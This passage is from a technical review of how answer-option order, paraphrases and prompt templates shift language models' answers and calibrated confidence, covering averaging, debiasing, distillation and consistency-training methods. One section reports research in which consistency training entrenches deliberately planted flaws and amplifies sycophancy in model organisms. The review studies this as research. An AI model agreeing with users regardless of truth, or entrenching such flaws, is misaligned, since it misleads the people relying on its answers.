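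Letter and position normally go together, because A always labels the first option. To separate their effects, the researchers changed the prompts for GPT-3.5 and measured the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions of the right answer. With the original prompt, it was 5.5 points. It hardly changed (5.1) when they shuffled the letters among the positions, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters. Some other models stayed biased without letters, so position matters too. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled didn't help (6.1), and asking it to reason step by step helped only a little (4.5).

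An invented example shows what this does to confidence. Suppose a model would give Mercury a probability of 0.5, Venus 0.3, Earth 0.1 and Mars 0.1 based on content alone. Suppose it also favors the letter A, and doubles the weight of whichever option has that label before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Order (A, B, C, D) | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
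| Venus, Earth, Mars, Mercury | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Earth, Mars, Mercury, Venus | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Mars, Mercury, Venus, Earth | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model's confidence in Mercury ranges from 0.38 to 0.67 across the orders, and under the second order it answers Venus. Its average confidence in Mercury across the orders is almost exactly what it would have given without the letter preference.

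### Averaging over orders

For an option $o$, the averaged probability is

$$\bar P(o) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal I} P\bigl(d_I(o) \mid x^I\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of orders, $x^I$ is the question with its options in order $I$, and $d_I(o)$ is the letter that labels $o$ in that order. If $\mathcal I$ contains all $n!$ orders, the result cannot depend on the order in which the options arrive. But each question then takes 24 passes through the model with four options, 120 with five and about 3.6 million with ten.

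Using only cyclic orders takes less computation because there are just $n$ of them. Each one moves the previous order's first option to the end, as in the table, so every option has each letter exactly once. This cancels a preference for a letter or position, but not effects that depend on which options are next to each other. For example, Venus comes directly after Mercury in three of the four cyclic orders and never directly before it.

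By the Brier identity, averaging also lowers the Brier score by the variance of the confidence across orders, which is 0.011 for Mercury in the table.

### PriDe's estimate of the letter preference

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also developed PriDe, a method that avoids most of the extra passes. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for the letter multiplied by its belief in the option's content. In cyclic orders each letter labels every option once, so the contents contribute equally to every letter, and any difference between letters must come from the preference:

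$$P_{\text{prior}}(d) = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal I}\log P(d \mid x^I)\Bigr).$$

The softmax rescales the exponentials of the averages so that they add up to 1. In the example, the letter A has probabilities of 0.67, 0.46, 0.18 and 0.18 over the four orders, with a geometric mean of 0.318. Each other letter has a geometric mean of 0.159. After rescaling, the preference is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, which is the doubling that the example started with.

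PriDe estimates the model's preference for each answer letter on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and averages the estimates. The model answers every other question once, and the program divides each letter's probability by the estimated preference for that letter. Under the second order in the table, this changes Mercury's probability from 0.38 back to 0.5 and Venus's from 0.46 back to 0.3. With four options and a 5% share, the method requires an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 passes per question. It needs no correctness labels.

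This correction is weak because it assumes that the model has the same letter preference on every question. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) tested a similar correction, which rescales the letters' probabilities so that each letter has the same average over the question set. With Llama-2-7B on RACE++, a reading-comprehension dataset, it raised accuracy only from 61.2% to 61.9%, while averaging over all 24 orders raised it to 68.3%. Fitting the correction separately to each question gave 66.7%. The preferred letter evidently changes from question to question, and a single global correction misses most of this variation.

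Neither paper reports a calibration figure. PriDe should lower confidence when the answer has a letter the model favors and raise it when it doesn't, so it should reduce disagreement between orders without doing much about general overconfidence. Averaging should reduce overconfidence more, since it lowers confidence wherever the model's answers differ between orders. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that cyclic averaging made the probabilities much flatter and changed even high-confidence answers, whereas PriDe mostly changed answers the model had been unsure of.

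### What averaging does to calibration

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, report calibration figures, which the earlier work lacks. They did no training, but measured answers and token-probability confidence in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used 300 questions from each of four sets and presented each question's options in eight orders: the four cyclic orders and the four cyclic orders of the reversed list. The answer changed under at least one order for 77% of questions with the smaller model and 55% with the larger. Much larger models are also affected. In Ding's small test, shuffling the options changed GPT-4.1's most common answer on 44% of the questions.

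The flip rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which the model chooses different options under an order from the first group and one from the reversed group. For the rows with four orders, the comparison is between the average over one group and the average over the other. Some rows use weights rounded to fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the model.

| Model | Orders averaged | Accuracy | Flip rate | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
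|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 16-bit weights | 1 | 67.4% | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| 1.7B, 16-bit weights | 4 | 71.2% | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.084 | 0.80 |
| 0.6B, 16-bit weights | 1 | 49.4% | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| 0.6B, 16-bit weights | 4 | 54.8% | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.032 | 0.72 |
| 0.6B, 4-bit weights | 1 | 35.1% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.332 | 0.56 |
| 0.6B, 4-bit weights | 4 | 47.8% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.66 |
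| 0.6B, 3-bit weights | 1 | 25.4% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.514 | 0.50 |
| 0.6B, 3-bit weights | 4 | 26.0% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.054 | 0.52 |

With 16-bit weights, averaging over four orders improved accuracy, answer consistency, ECE and AUROC in both models. Most of the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence. The larger model's confidence fell by 12 points while its accuracy rose by 4, but it was still overconfident.

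The same averaging lowered the 4-bit model's confidence too much. This model answered A in 78% of cases. When asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, it chose A under all four cyclic orders, whichever option was there, but the right answer (flashlights and batteries) still had the highest average probability, at 0.38 against 0.24. Over all questions, averaging raised accuracy by 12.6 points and lowered mean confidence to 0.39, which is below the model's accuracy. Averages of calibrated forecasts tend to be underconfident, but the forecasts averaged here were badly overconfident.

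With 3-bit weights, the model did no better than guessing, but averaging lowered its ECE from 0.514 to 0.054. Its AUROC stayed near 0.5, so the low ECE means only that the model now gives roughly 30% confidence to guesses that are right about a quarter of the time.

Cyclic averaging also left some disagreement, since averaging over the four cyclic orders and averaging over their reversals led to different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller 16-bit model and 15% for the larger one. Averaging log probabilities instead gave lower flip rates in all eight settings where the model still did better than guessing, with about the same accuracy.

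Each order needs its own pass through the model, so Khan and colleagues compared running more orders with using more precise weights, counting the bytes of weights that the computer reads. Two orders with 6-bit weights required 78% as many bytes as one order with 16-bit weights and were 4.1 points more accurate for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger. Two orders with 4-bit weights required even fewer bytes, but were 9.0 and 2.6 points less accurate than the single 16-bit pass. Khan and colleagues recommend using 6-bit weights and, if more bytes can be read, running up to four orders. They tested only two small models and the simplest rounding method, so these trade-offs may not hold for larger models.

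A model's bias score can also fall without its answers becoming more consistent. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that a common score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers, is exactly the product of the share of questions whose answer changes with the order of the options and how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. Questions with a stable answer add nothing to the score, because a stable answer falls on every letter once over the cyclic orders. A model that changes its answer on 40% of questions with an unevenness of 0.1 has the same score, 0.04, as one that changes its answer on 20% with an unevenness of 0.2. Only the share of questions whose answer changes measures consistency, and neither factor uses correctness labels.

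The order of worked examples placed before a question mattered less for calibration in the one test reported in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025). Averaging over eight random orders lowered ECE from 0.320 to 0.310 and the Brier score by 0.013, with accuracy almost unchanged at 43%.

### Teaching a student the averaged prediction

Training can move the cost of averaging from every use of the model to a single training run. Liusie and colleagues trained a small student model to predict, from one order, the probabilities that a large teacher model gives on average over all orders. The loss is

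$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\bar P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x^I)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\bar P$ is the teacher's averaged distribution over the options and $P_\theta$ is the student's distribution for one order. This is a one-sided penalty with the average as its fixed target. In the planet example, a student that copied the teacher's biased predictions would have a loss of 0.066 under the first order and 0.053 under the second, and a student that gave 0.49, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 under both would have none. The method therefore trains token-probability confidence as well as answers, and it needs no correctness labels.

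The researchers measured accuracy and permutation sensitivity, which is the average distance between the probabilities under two orders. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0.28 for the first two orders in the planet example. The results below are for RACE++, with Llama-2-7B as the teacher.

| Model | Accuracy | Permutation sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 |
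| Teacher, average over 24 orders | 68.3% | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa-base student | 26.9% | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa-large student | 47.9% | 0.11 |
| DeBERTa-large student that also receives one teacher answer | 68.1% | 0.25 |

The students have 110 million (base) or 330 million (large) parameters. The base student gives nearly the same probabilities under every order, but only because it learned almost nothing about the task, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Its confidence is consistent but uninformative, which can't be detected without also measuring accuracy.

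The last row is a variant for tasks too hard for a small model. The student receives the question and one answer sampled from the teacher under a single order, and learns to predict the averaged probabilities from both. Each question then takes one teacher pass and one student pass. This variant nearly matched the averaged teacher's accuracy but recovered less of its stability, because the student's predictions kept some of the sampled answer's bias.

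On an easier task, choosing the more coherent of two summaries, the plain large student was 65.1% accurate with a sensitivity of 0.04. Its teacher, an 11-billion-parameter model, was 61.6% accurate with a sensitivity of 0.42 using one order, and 68.9% accurate when averaged over both orders.

The labels are easy to obtain, but the teacher needs 24 passes per training question, and the student needed about 30,000 RACE++ questions to match the averaged teacher's accuracy, compared with 2,000 for summary coherence. If the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, a program can estimate them by sampling the teacher's answers under random option orders and using each answer's share of the samples. Performance stopped improving at about 32 samples per question.

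Liusie and colleagues did not measure calibration. A student that matches its target should have the same calibration as the average. If the teacher is as sensitive to order as Llama-2-7B, the student's confidence should therefore be much lower than the teacher's confidence under one order, and closer to the student's accuracy. The student could also be underconfident, as the averaged 4-bit Qwen model was. Correcting this would require fitting the averages to correctness labels before training the student on them.

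### Rewarding the same answer under every order

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for large models, samples several replies to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extended the group to several orders of the same question's answer options, but the method trains the model's answers rather than its stated confidence.

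For a four-option question, they used the four cyclic orders and the fully reversed order, which breaks up the neighbors that cyclic orders preserve, and sampled eight replies under each. The reward for a reply is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{con}}.$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the next two are small adjustments for length and format. The consistency reward $r_{\text{con}}$ is 1 if the reply chooses the most common option among all forty replies, and −1 if it chooses another option or if two options tie for first. The weight λ is 1.

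Suppose the model answers "Mercury" in all eight replies under three of the orders and "Venus" in all eight under the other two. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal about correctness here, because the replies within each order all have the same reward. The permutation-aware version compares all forty replies. If we leave out length and format, each Mercury reply gets a reward of 2 and each Venus reply −2, for an average of 0.4. After division by the standard deviation, Mercury replies have an advantage of 0.82 and Venus replies −1.22, so training favors Mercury under every order.

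If the majority is wrong, the reward may not favor the correct answer. When 24 replies say Venus and 16 say Mercury, the correct answer, Mercury, earns 1 − λ and Venus earns λ − 1. With λ = 1 both earn zero, so training doesn't favor Mercury, and with λ = 2 it would favor Venus. Experiments with different values of λ only weakly support this concern. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 75.0% to 73.0% on TinyMMLU, a small sample of MMLU, but raised it slightly on the graduate-level questions in GPQA.

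The researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B answer MMLU training questions with the options in different orders, and kept for training only the questions where its answers differed. This concentrates training on questions where the order matters, but it removes every question to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

They then tested the trained models under all 24 orders, always taking the most probable reply. Answer consistency is the average share of the 24 orders in which a model chose its most common option. The last column is consistency minus the accuracy of that option, calculated from the reported figures.

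| Question set | Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy of most common answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | None | 27.3% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 12.8 |
| GPQA | GRPO | 29.5% | 55.6% | 29.7% | 25.9 |
| GPQA | Permutation-aware | 32.1% | 57.2% | 33.2% | 24.0 |
| TinyMMLU | None | 54.2% | 68.9% | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| TinyMMLU | GRPO | 67.3% | 77.9% | 73.0% | 4.9 |
| TinyMMLU | Permutation-aware | 67.9% | 81.9% | 75.0% | 6.9 |
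| ARC-Challenge (school science) | None | 73.0% | 82.5% | 78.9% | 3.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | GRPO | 89.0% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Permutation-aware | 89.3% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 0.3 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary GRPO, which used the same orders but treated each one as a separate question. The cross-order comparison and the consistency reward added between 1 and 4 points of consistency. On TinyMMLU, each gave a smaller gain alone, with consistency of 78.8% for the reward and 79.4% for the comparison. On GPQA, adding both raised all three measures by 0.8 to 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B had the largest gain there. The accuracy of its most common answer rose from 43.8% with GRPO to 56.7%, although its average accuracy over the orders rose only from 40.4% to 42.3%.

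Zheng, Yuan and colleagues reported no calibration figure, but the gap column gives a lower bound on ECE for a program that uses the share of orders that agree as its confidence. The program's average confidence is then the consistency figure, so its ECE can't be smaller than the gap. For Llama, training shrank the gap on the two easier sets but nearly doubled it on GPQA, where consistency rose by 17 points and the accuracy of the most common answer by only 6. Agreement across orders therefore became a less reliable sign of correctness on the hardest questions, where users most need one. The gap doesn't measure verbalized confidence or the probability of a single answer. Both could well rise too, since the reward makes one answer more likely under every order, but nobody measured them.

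The trained stability also depends on how the options are changed. Reordering in training changed the options' letters and positions together. When the researchers changed only the letters and kept the positions fixed, the Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 80.7%, compared with 89.3% under ordinary reordering. Its consistency was higher, at 95.6%, meaning it gave the same wrong answer more often.

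### Verbalized confidence under reordering

The confidence a model states can behave differently from its token probabilities. Xi and colleagues asked their reasoning models each multiple-choice question under four cyclic orders of the options, with five samples per order. The original model's stated confidence barely changed between orders because, as in the paraphrase measurements, it was near 0.9 for almost every answer. Averaging it over orders would change little.

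Xi and colleagues trained with two of the targets compared earlier, the accuracy of the sampled replies and the probe score, and used no agreement penalty. They shuffled the answer options separately for each of the twenty replies to a training question, which made verbalized confidence respond to order-related uncertainty. On test questions where the most common answer changed with the order, the models were right about 44% of the time. The original model's average confidence on these questions was 0.85, compared with 0.62 after training on probe scores and 0.51 after training on accuracy. The accuracy target probably did better here because it directly measures how often a change of order leads to a wrong answer when replies are sampled under different orders.

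On questions where the model gave the same wrong answer under every order, it was right only 4% to 7% of the time, yet every confidence measure, trained or not, averaged between 0.65 and 0.89. Averaging over all 24 orders wouldn't help here, since the answers already agree. Permutation-aware GRPO would leave these questions out of its training data if its filter detected them.

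## Training on paraphrased questions and varied prompt templates

Training can cover every order of a question's answer options but only a sample of its possible paraphrases and prompt templates. Training on paraphrases and templates is therefore useful only if the model's confidence also stays stable on wordings and templates it has not seen.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained models to give consistent confidence across paraphrases or templates and reported both calibration and discrimination. Such training could help, because rewording the request for confidence changes the number that models without it give, in tests by Xia and colleagues and in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*.

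Existing studies cover parts of the problem. Several train models to give the same answer when the wording or template changes. This training also changes token-probability confidence, but the studies' main results are about answers. Others train models so that their confidence matches their accuracy, and test whether the improvement carries over to another kind of request.

### Restating the question before answering

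Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to write their own paraphrase of a question before answering it. RoParQ is also the name of the question set, which contains multiple-choice questions that a model answers reliably in one wording and unreliably in another. Choi built it in four steps:

1. Collect about 142,000 questions from MMLU, ARC, CommonsenseQA and MathQA, and remove those that are hard to paraphrase safely, such as questions with a reading passage, a blank to fill in or fewer than ten words. This left 31,610.
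2. Ask Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one paraphrase each, so that every question has three wordings. The answer options stay unchanged.
3. Have Llama-3.1-8B answer each wording under eight random orders of the options. A wording counts as "perfectly correct" if all eight answers are right.
4. Keep the question if one or two of its three wordings are perfectly correct.

The last step kept 10,274 questions. The share kept ranged from 16% of the remaining questions in ARC to 39% in MathQA. Choi calls the kept cases "inconsistent confidence", but the selection depends only on whether the model answers correctly under every option order, not on a stated confidence or token probability.

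Choi then fine-tuned three small models with LoRA on 70% of the questions. Each training example contains the original question and a paraphrase. The prompt instructs the model to restate the question, paraphrase it, check that the same option is still right, and then answer. The loss does not compare the model's answers to different wordings, so any gain in consistency has to come from the habit of restating, which may turn different wordings into a form that the model handles similarly.

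The score, XParaCon, measures the spread of accuracy across wordings:

$$\mathrm{XParaCon} = -\log_2\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\Bigr),$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy on the three wordings of question $i$. If every question had accuracies of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, the average standard deviation would be 0.204 and the score 2.29. Higher scores are better, and each extra point halves the spread. The table gives the scores on held-out questions, with the spread calculated back from them.

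| Model and subject | Accuracy, before → after | XParaCon, before → after | Average spread, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.781 → 0.798 | 2.186 → 2.629 | 0.220 → 0.162 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.738 → 0.685 | 1.924 → 2.316 | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 0.697 → 0.735 | 2.663 → 2.854 | 0.158 → 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.344 → 0.405 | 2.728 → 2.617 | 0.151 → 0.163 |
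| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 0.802 → 0.821 | 2.848 → 2.920 | 0.139 → 0.132 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.942 → 0.951 | 4.489 → 4.856 | 0.045 → 0.035 |

Consistency rose in five of the six cases, but on mathematics the Llama model became more consistent while losing 5.3 points of accuracy. If its confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence would have grown by that amount.

Mistral's consistency on mathematics fell while its accuracy rose, possibly because training moved some questions from always wrong to sometimes right. A question that a model gets wrong under every wording and order has a spread of zero and counts as perfectly consistent, so getting it right sometimes improves accuracy but increases the spread. Always-wrong questions are probably also why the untrained Mistral model, right only 34% of the time, had a smaller spread than the Llama model, right 74% of the time.

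Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the gains to training. First, Choi selected the questions because Llama-3.1-8B answered them inconsistently, then fine-tuned and tested the same model. Almost any change to its weights would tend to reduce the spread on questions chosen this way. Llama did improve more than the other two models, which were not used to select the questions. Second, the fine-tuned models answered a prompt that asked for a paraphrase and a check, while the original models answered an ordinary prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt alone.

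The study measured only answers, not confidence. A model that writes a paraphrase and checks its answer against it could lower its confidence when the two conflict. It could also write the check as a formality and become more confident in all its answers. To distinguish these outcomes, a study would need to ask for the model's confidence after the check and compare it with accuracy.

### Copying the response to a clean prompt

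Another form of training pairs a clean prompt with an altered version, which might add "I think the answer is Venus". The model's output on the clean prompt becomes the target for the altered one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. Chua and colleagues (2024) match output tokens, and Irpan and colleagues (2025) match activations in the residual stream, the internal vectors that each layer reads and adds to. The 2026 paper matches attention weights and activations elsewhere in the network, and applies all of these methods to attacks that try to change a model's behavior. The methods target behavior, and confidence changes only as a by-product.

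Applied to confidence, this is the one-sided penalty described earlier, with the confidence on the clean prompt held fixed. If the user's remark lowers the model's confidence in Mercury from 0.9 to 0.6, training would raise it back to 0.9. This is an improvement only if 0.9 was accurate.

The exact training target matters more for confidence than for answers. Suppose the model gives Mercury a probability of 0.6 and Venus 0.4 under the clean prompt, and that its favored answers in such cases are right 60% of the time. The table shows how a model that learned each target exactly would respond to the altered prompt.

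| Target | Confidence in Mercury | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution under the clean prompt | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| One randomly sampled answer per question | 0.60, averaged over many such questions | 0.240 |
| More probable answer among three samples | 0.94 | 0.353 |
| Most probable answer | Nearly 1 | 0.400 |

The model favors the same answer with all four targets, so a test of answer consistency wouldn't distinguish them. But the last two make the model overconfident. With three samples, Venus becomes the target only if all three are Venus, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064. Mercury is the target the rest of the time, so the model learns to give it a probability of 0.94.

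Matching activations between the clean and altered prompts doesn't require choosing a single answer. If the final activations just before the answer are identical under both prompts, the probabilities of the first answer token are identical too, because the model computes them from those activations. The model then has the same confidence on the altered prompt as on the clean one, including any error in that confidence.

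In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani studied what happens when training stabilises bad behavior. One of their methods, Self-Confidence, samples three replies to a prompt and uses the one with the highest average log probability per token as the training label. This average is the logarithm of the geometric mean that Kim and Kang use as token-probability confidence, so the method trains the model on whichever of its replies it is most confident in, without using correctness labels.

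In the planet example, one round raises the probability of the favored answer from 0.6 to 0.94, and a second round would raise it above 0.999. The increase would be the same even if the favored answer were wrong. The method samples at a temperature of 0.7, which favors probable tokens, so the actual increase would be slightly larger.

Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training can entrench misalignment. Pres and colleagues, who favor consistency training, cite Africa and Mani's work as evidence that it can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The experiments used "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. They did not test confidence, but the risk is similar. A model that is equally overconfident on every paraphrase is already consistent, so consistency training alone does not correct it, whereas an anchor loss with correctness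 labels penalizes the overconfidence.

Prompts with and without a user's opinion also may not be equivalent, because the opinion can be evidence about the answer. Suppose that a model has 0.9 confidence in Mercury and 0.1 in Venus, and that users say "I think it's Venus" 70% of the time when Venus is right and 10% of the time when Mercury is right. Given that remark, the model's confidence in Mercury should fall to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.07) ≈ 0.56. Training the model to ignore the remark would keep its confidence at 0.9, which is reasonable if such remarks carry no information, as in a test with random hints, but not if users tend to know the answer. A paraphrase adds no evidence, so the model's confidence should stay the same.

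### Fine-tuning on many templates

Templates can affect calibration even when they add no information about the question. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, fine-tuning models to follow instructions raised ECE by an average of 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, raised ECE by another 2.7 points and the Brier score by 1.5 points. Accuracy still improved by 1.1 points.

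The simplest remedy is to vary the template during fine-tuning. Sadrieh (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis. Training and evaluation targeted the quality of answers, not confidence. Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets with human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with different tasks and new templates. The main score was Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's reply in the same order.

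Sadrieh's first finding is that average scores hide much of the variation between templates. Earlier studies typically compared a model's average score under the best template with its average under the worst. If one template leads to right answers on half of the questions and another template on the other half, both averages are 50%, even though the result changes on every question. Sadrieh therefore compared the gap between the best and worst template on each question with the gap between template averages. Averaging hid a mean of 54% of the variation on individual questions, and more than 70% on two datasets. Two templates with the same average confidence can likewise disagree on many questions, as templates A and B did in the earlier example.

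The variance of each question's score across templates, averaged over questions, measures this variation. Like XParaCon, it gives a perfect result to a question that the model always gets wrong. Sadrieh therefore counted only questions that the model answered reasonably well under at least one template. A confidence measure needs a similar safeguard, because a model that always states 95% confidence would also have zero variance.

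Sadrieh compared three schedules for mixing templates. Mixing all templates and questions at random usually worked best, raising the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points across the four models compared with training on a single template. The second schedule used one template per batch, the group of examples that the model processes before a weight update. It was based on PAFT, an earlier method that uses paraphrased prompts from a commercial language model and switches to another prompt after a fixed number of training steps. This schedule beat random mixing only on the smallest Llama model, with a gain of 5.9 points against 4.1. The third schedule, which put every template for a question in the same batch, performed worst.

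In the two small models, increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to an average of about six also generally raised the average and worst-template scores and lowered the variance, though each added template helped less than the one before. Choosing one good template was not an adequate replacement for using several, since the best single template for one small model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of datasets.

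Random mixing improved accuracy more than stability. Its variance was only average among the methods, and across all methods the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of its average score. Models can evidently learn to answer well under many templates without learning to answer each question consistently across them.

Scores that only rank the options hide some of this variation. The differences between templates shrank when Sadrieh had the models choose the option with the highest probability instead of writing an answer. But an option can stay in first place while its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so a stable ranking is weak evidence of stable token-probability confidence.

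*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) gives a more favorable result for a narrower skill. The researchers used a single prompt template to fine-tune twelve models to draw random numbers from a distribution specified in the prompt, such as one with a given average. They then tested the models on four versions of the prompt, including one that began with an irrelevant remark about the weather and one that gave the same parameters in a structured data format.

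After training, every model's worst prompt version gave a distribution closer to the target than its best version had before training. The results also varied less across versions, though partly because the errors were smaller overall. The models were trained to match a distribution stated in the prompt, whereas confidence in an answer requires estimating a probability that the prompt doesn't give. Still, the result suggests that a model can keep what it learned from one template when the template changes slightly.

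### Penalising differences between templates

The closest existing method to an agreement penalty on confidence is PPCL, which Sadrieh tested alongside the template schedules. It trains the model on the right response under several templates and adds a penalty when its token distributions differ between them. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1, p_2) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p_1 + p_2),$$

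where each $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token, averaged over the tokens of the response. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and always finite.

For a one-token answer, PPCL's objective closely resembles the one from the earlier section on training losses. The ordinary loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. It is a proper scoring rule, so it can serve as the anchor, with the divergence as the agreement penalty. Suppose the model's probability for Mercury is 0.9 under one template and 0.6 under another, with the rest on Venus. The ordinary loss averages 0.31 if Mercury is right and 1.61 if Venus is right, but the divergence is 0.063 in both cases. PPCL therefore trains token-probability confidence to agree across templates, even though its purpose is to stabilise answers.

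The templates must have the same target text. A template whose target is "yes" can't be compared directly with one whose target is "true", so Sadrieh grouped templates by target text and kept the largest group for each dataset.

On new questions from the training datasets, asked with the training templates, PPCL gave the two Llama models lower divergence between the distributions than any other method did. This advantage disappeared on unseen tasks and templates. For the Qwen models, PPCL did not achieve the lowest divergence even on the training templates.

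Results for the answers were also uneven. PPCL was the best method on every measure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. Sadrieh tuned the penalty weight only on the smallest Llama model, so a different weight might have helped on the other models.

Lower divergence was associated with steadier answers only on the training templates. Across methods, Sadrieh's rank correlation between divergence and variance was about 0.7 on those templates and close to zero on unseen tasks. An agreement penalty on confidence could fail in the same way, so testing it only on the training templates could overstate its benefit. The thesis's main measures did not include calibration or discrimination, so it is unclear whether the Llama models' closer probabilities were also more accurate.

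Another method, CoIN, pulls the model's internal states for the same question together and pushes the states for different questions apart. The original version aligned the states at the end of the answer but not at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to answer. Sadrieh moved the loss to the end of the prompt in the two small models. The measure of alignment rose to 0.61, from 0.21 and 0.08, but the answers did not become steadier, and the average score fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other. There is therefore no reason to assume that similar internal states would guarantee similar confidence.

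Sadrieh's own methods change how training combines templates. Each template produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every weight. In the small Llama model, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient, finds the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the values that point that way. If three templates push a weight by +4, +3 and −2, the ordinary average is 1.67, and Prompt-TIES gives 3.5.

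Prompt-TIES and a variant that randomly drops gradient entries cut the variance by about half in the two small models, with little loss of accuracy. The advantage disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

Training for consistency again made some mistakes more consistent. Sadrieh examined the six questions on which the small Llama model's answers had varied most between templates. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, and for one of the six it was wrong every time. A program that used the share of matching answers as confidence would now give that mistake the maximum value. Gradient merging uses the right responses as targets, but choosing the majority direction among templates does not in itself separate right answers from wrong ones.

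### Training one way of reporting confidence and testing another

Some changes to how a prompt asks for confidence should change the reply in a known way. A confidence of 0.8 should become 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.2 if the prompt asks for the probability that the answer is wrong. Pres and colleagues call this an equivariance, as opposed to an invariance, where the output should stay the same. Training a model to give the same reply to all of these prompts would therefore teach it to write the wrong number for some of them.

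Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained confidence directly and tested a larger change of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on two tasks. In the single-question task, the model answers and states a confidence from 0 to 1. In the pairwise task, it sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The tasks are not equivalent, but their results should be consistent, because a model that states 0.9 for one question and 0.6 for another should choose the first.

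The researchers derived the training labels for both tasks from the share of sampled answers that matched. For the single-question task, the label was the usual accuracy of answers with that share, plus a little noise to keep the model from memorising a few fixed values. For the pairwise task, the label was the question with the higher share. A model that learned the underlying quantity could therefore have used it for both tasks.

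Training on single questions worked well on new questions from the same datasets. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. On MMLU-Pro, its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Accuracy hardly changed, so the better AUROC came from better confidence scores rather than better answers. Training on all three datasets together worked about as well as training on each separately.

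Training on one task did not improve the other. The next table shows GPT-4.1-mini's verbalized confidence on single questions from two datasets not used in training, TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA (medical questions).

| Task in training | AUROC, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, MetaMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Single question | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
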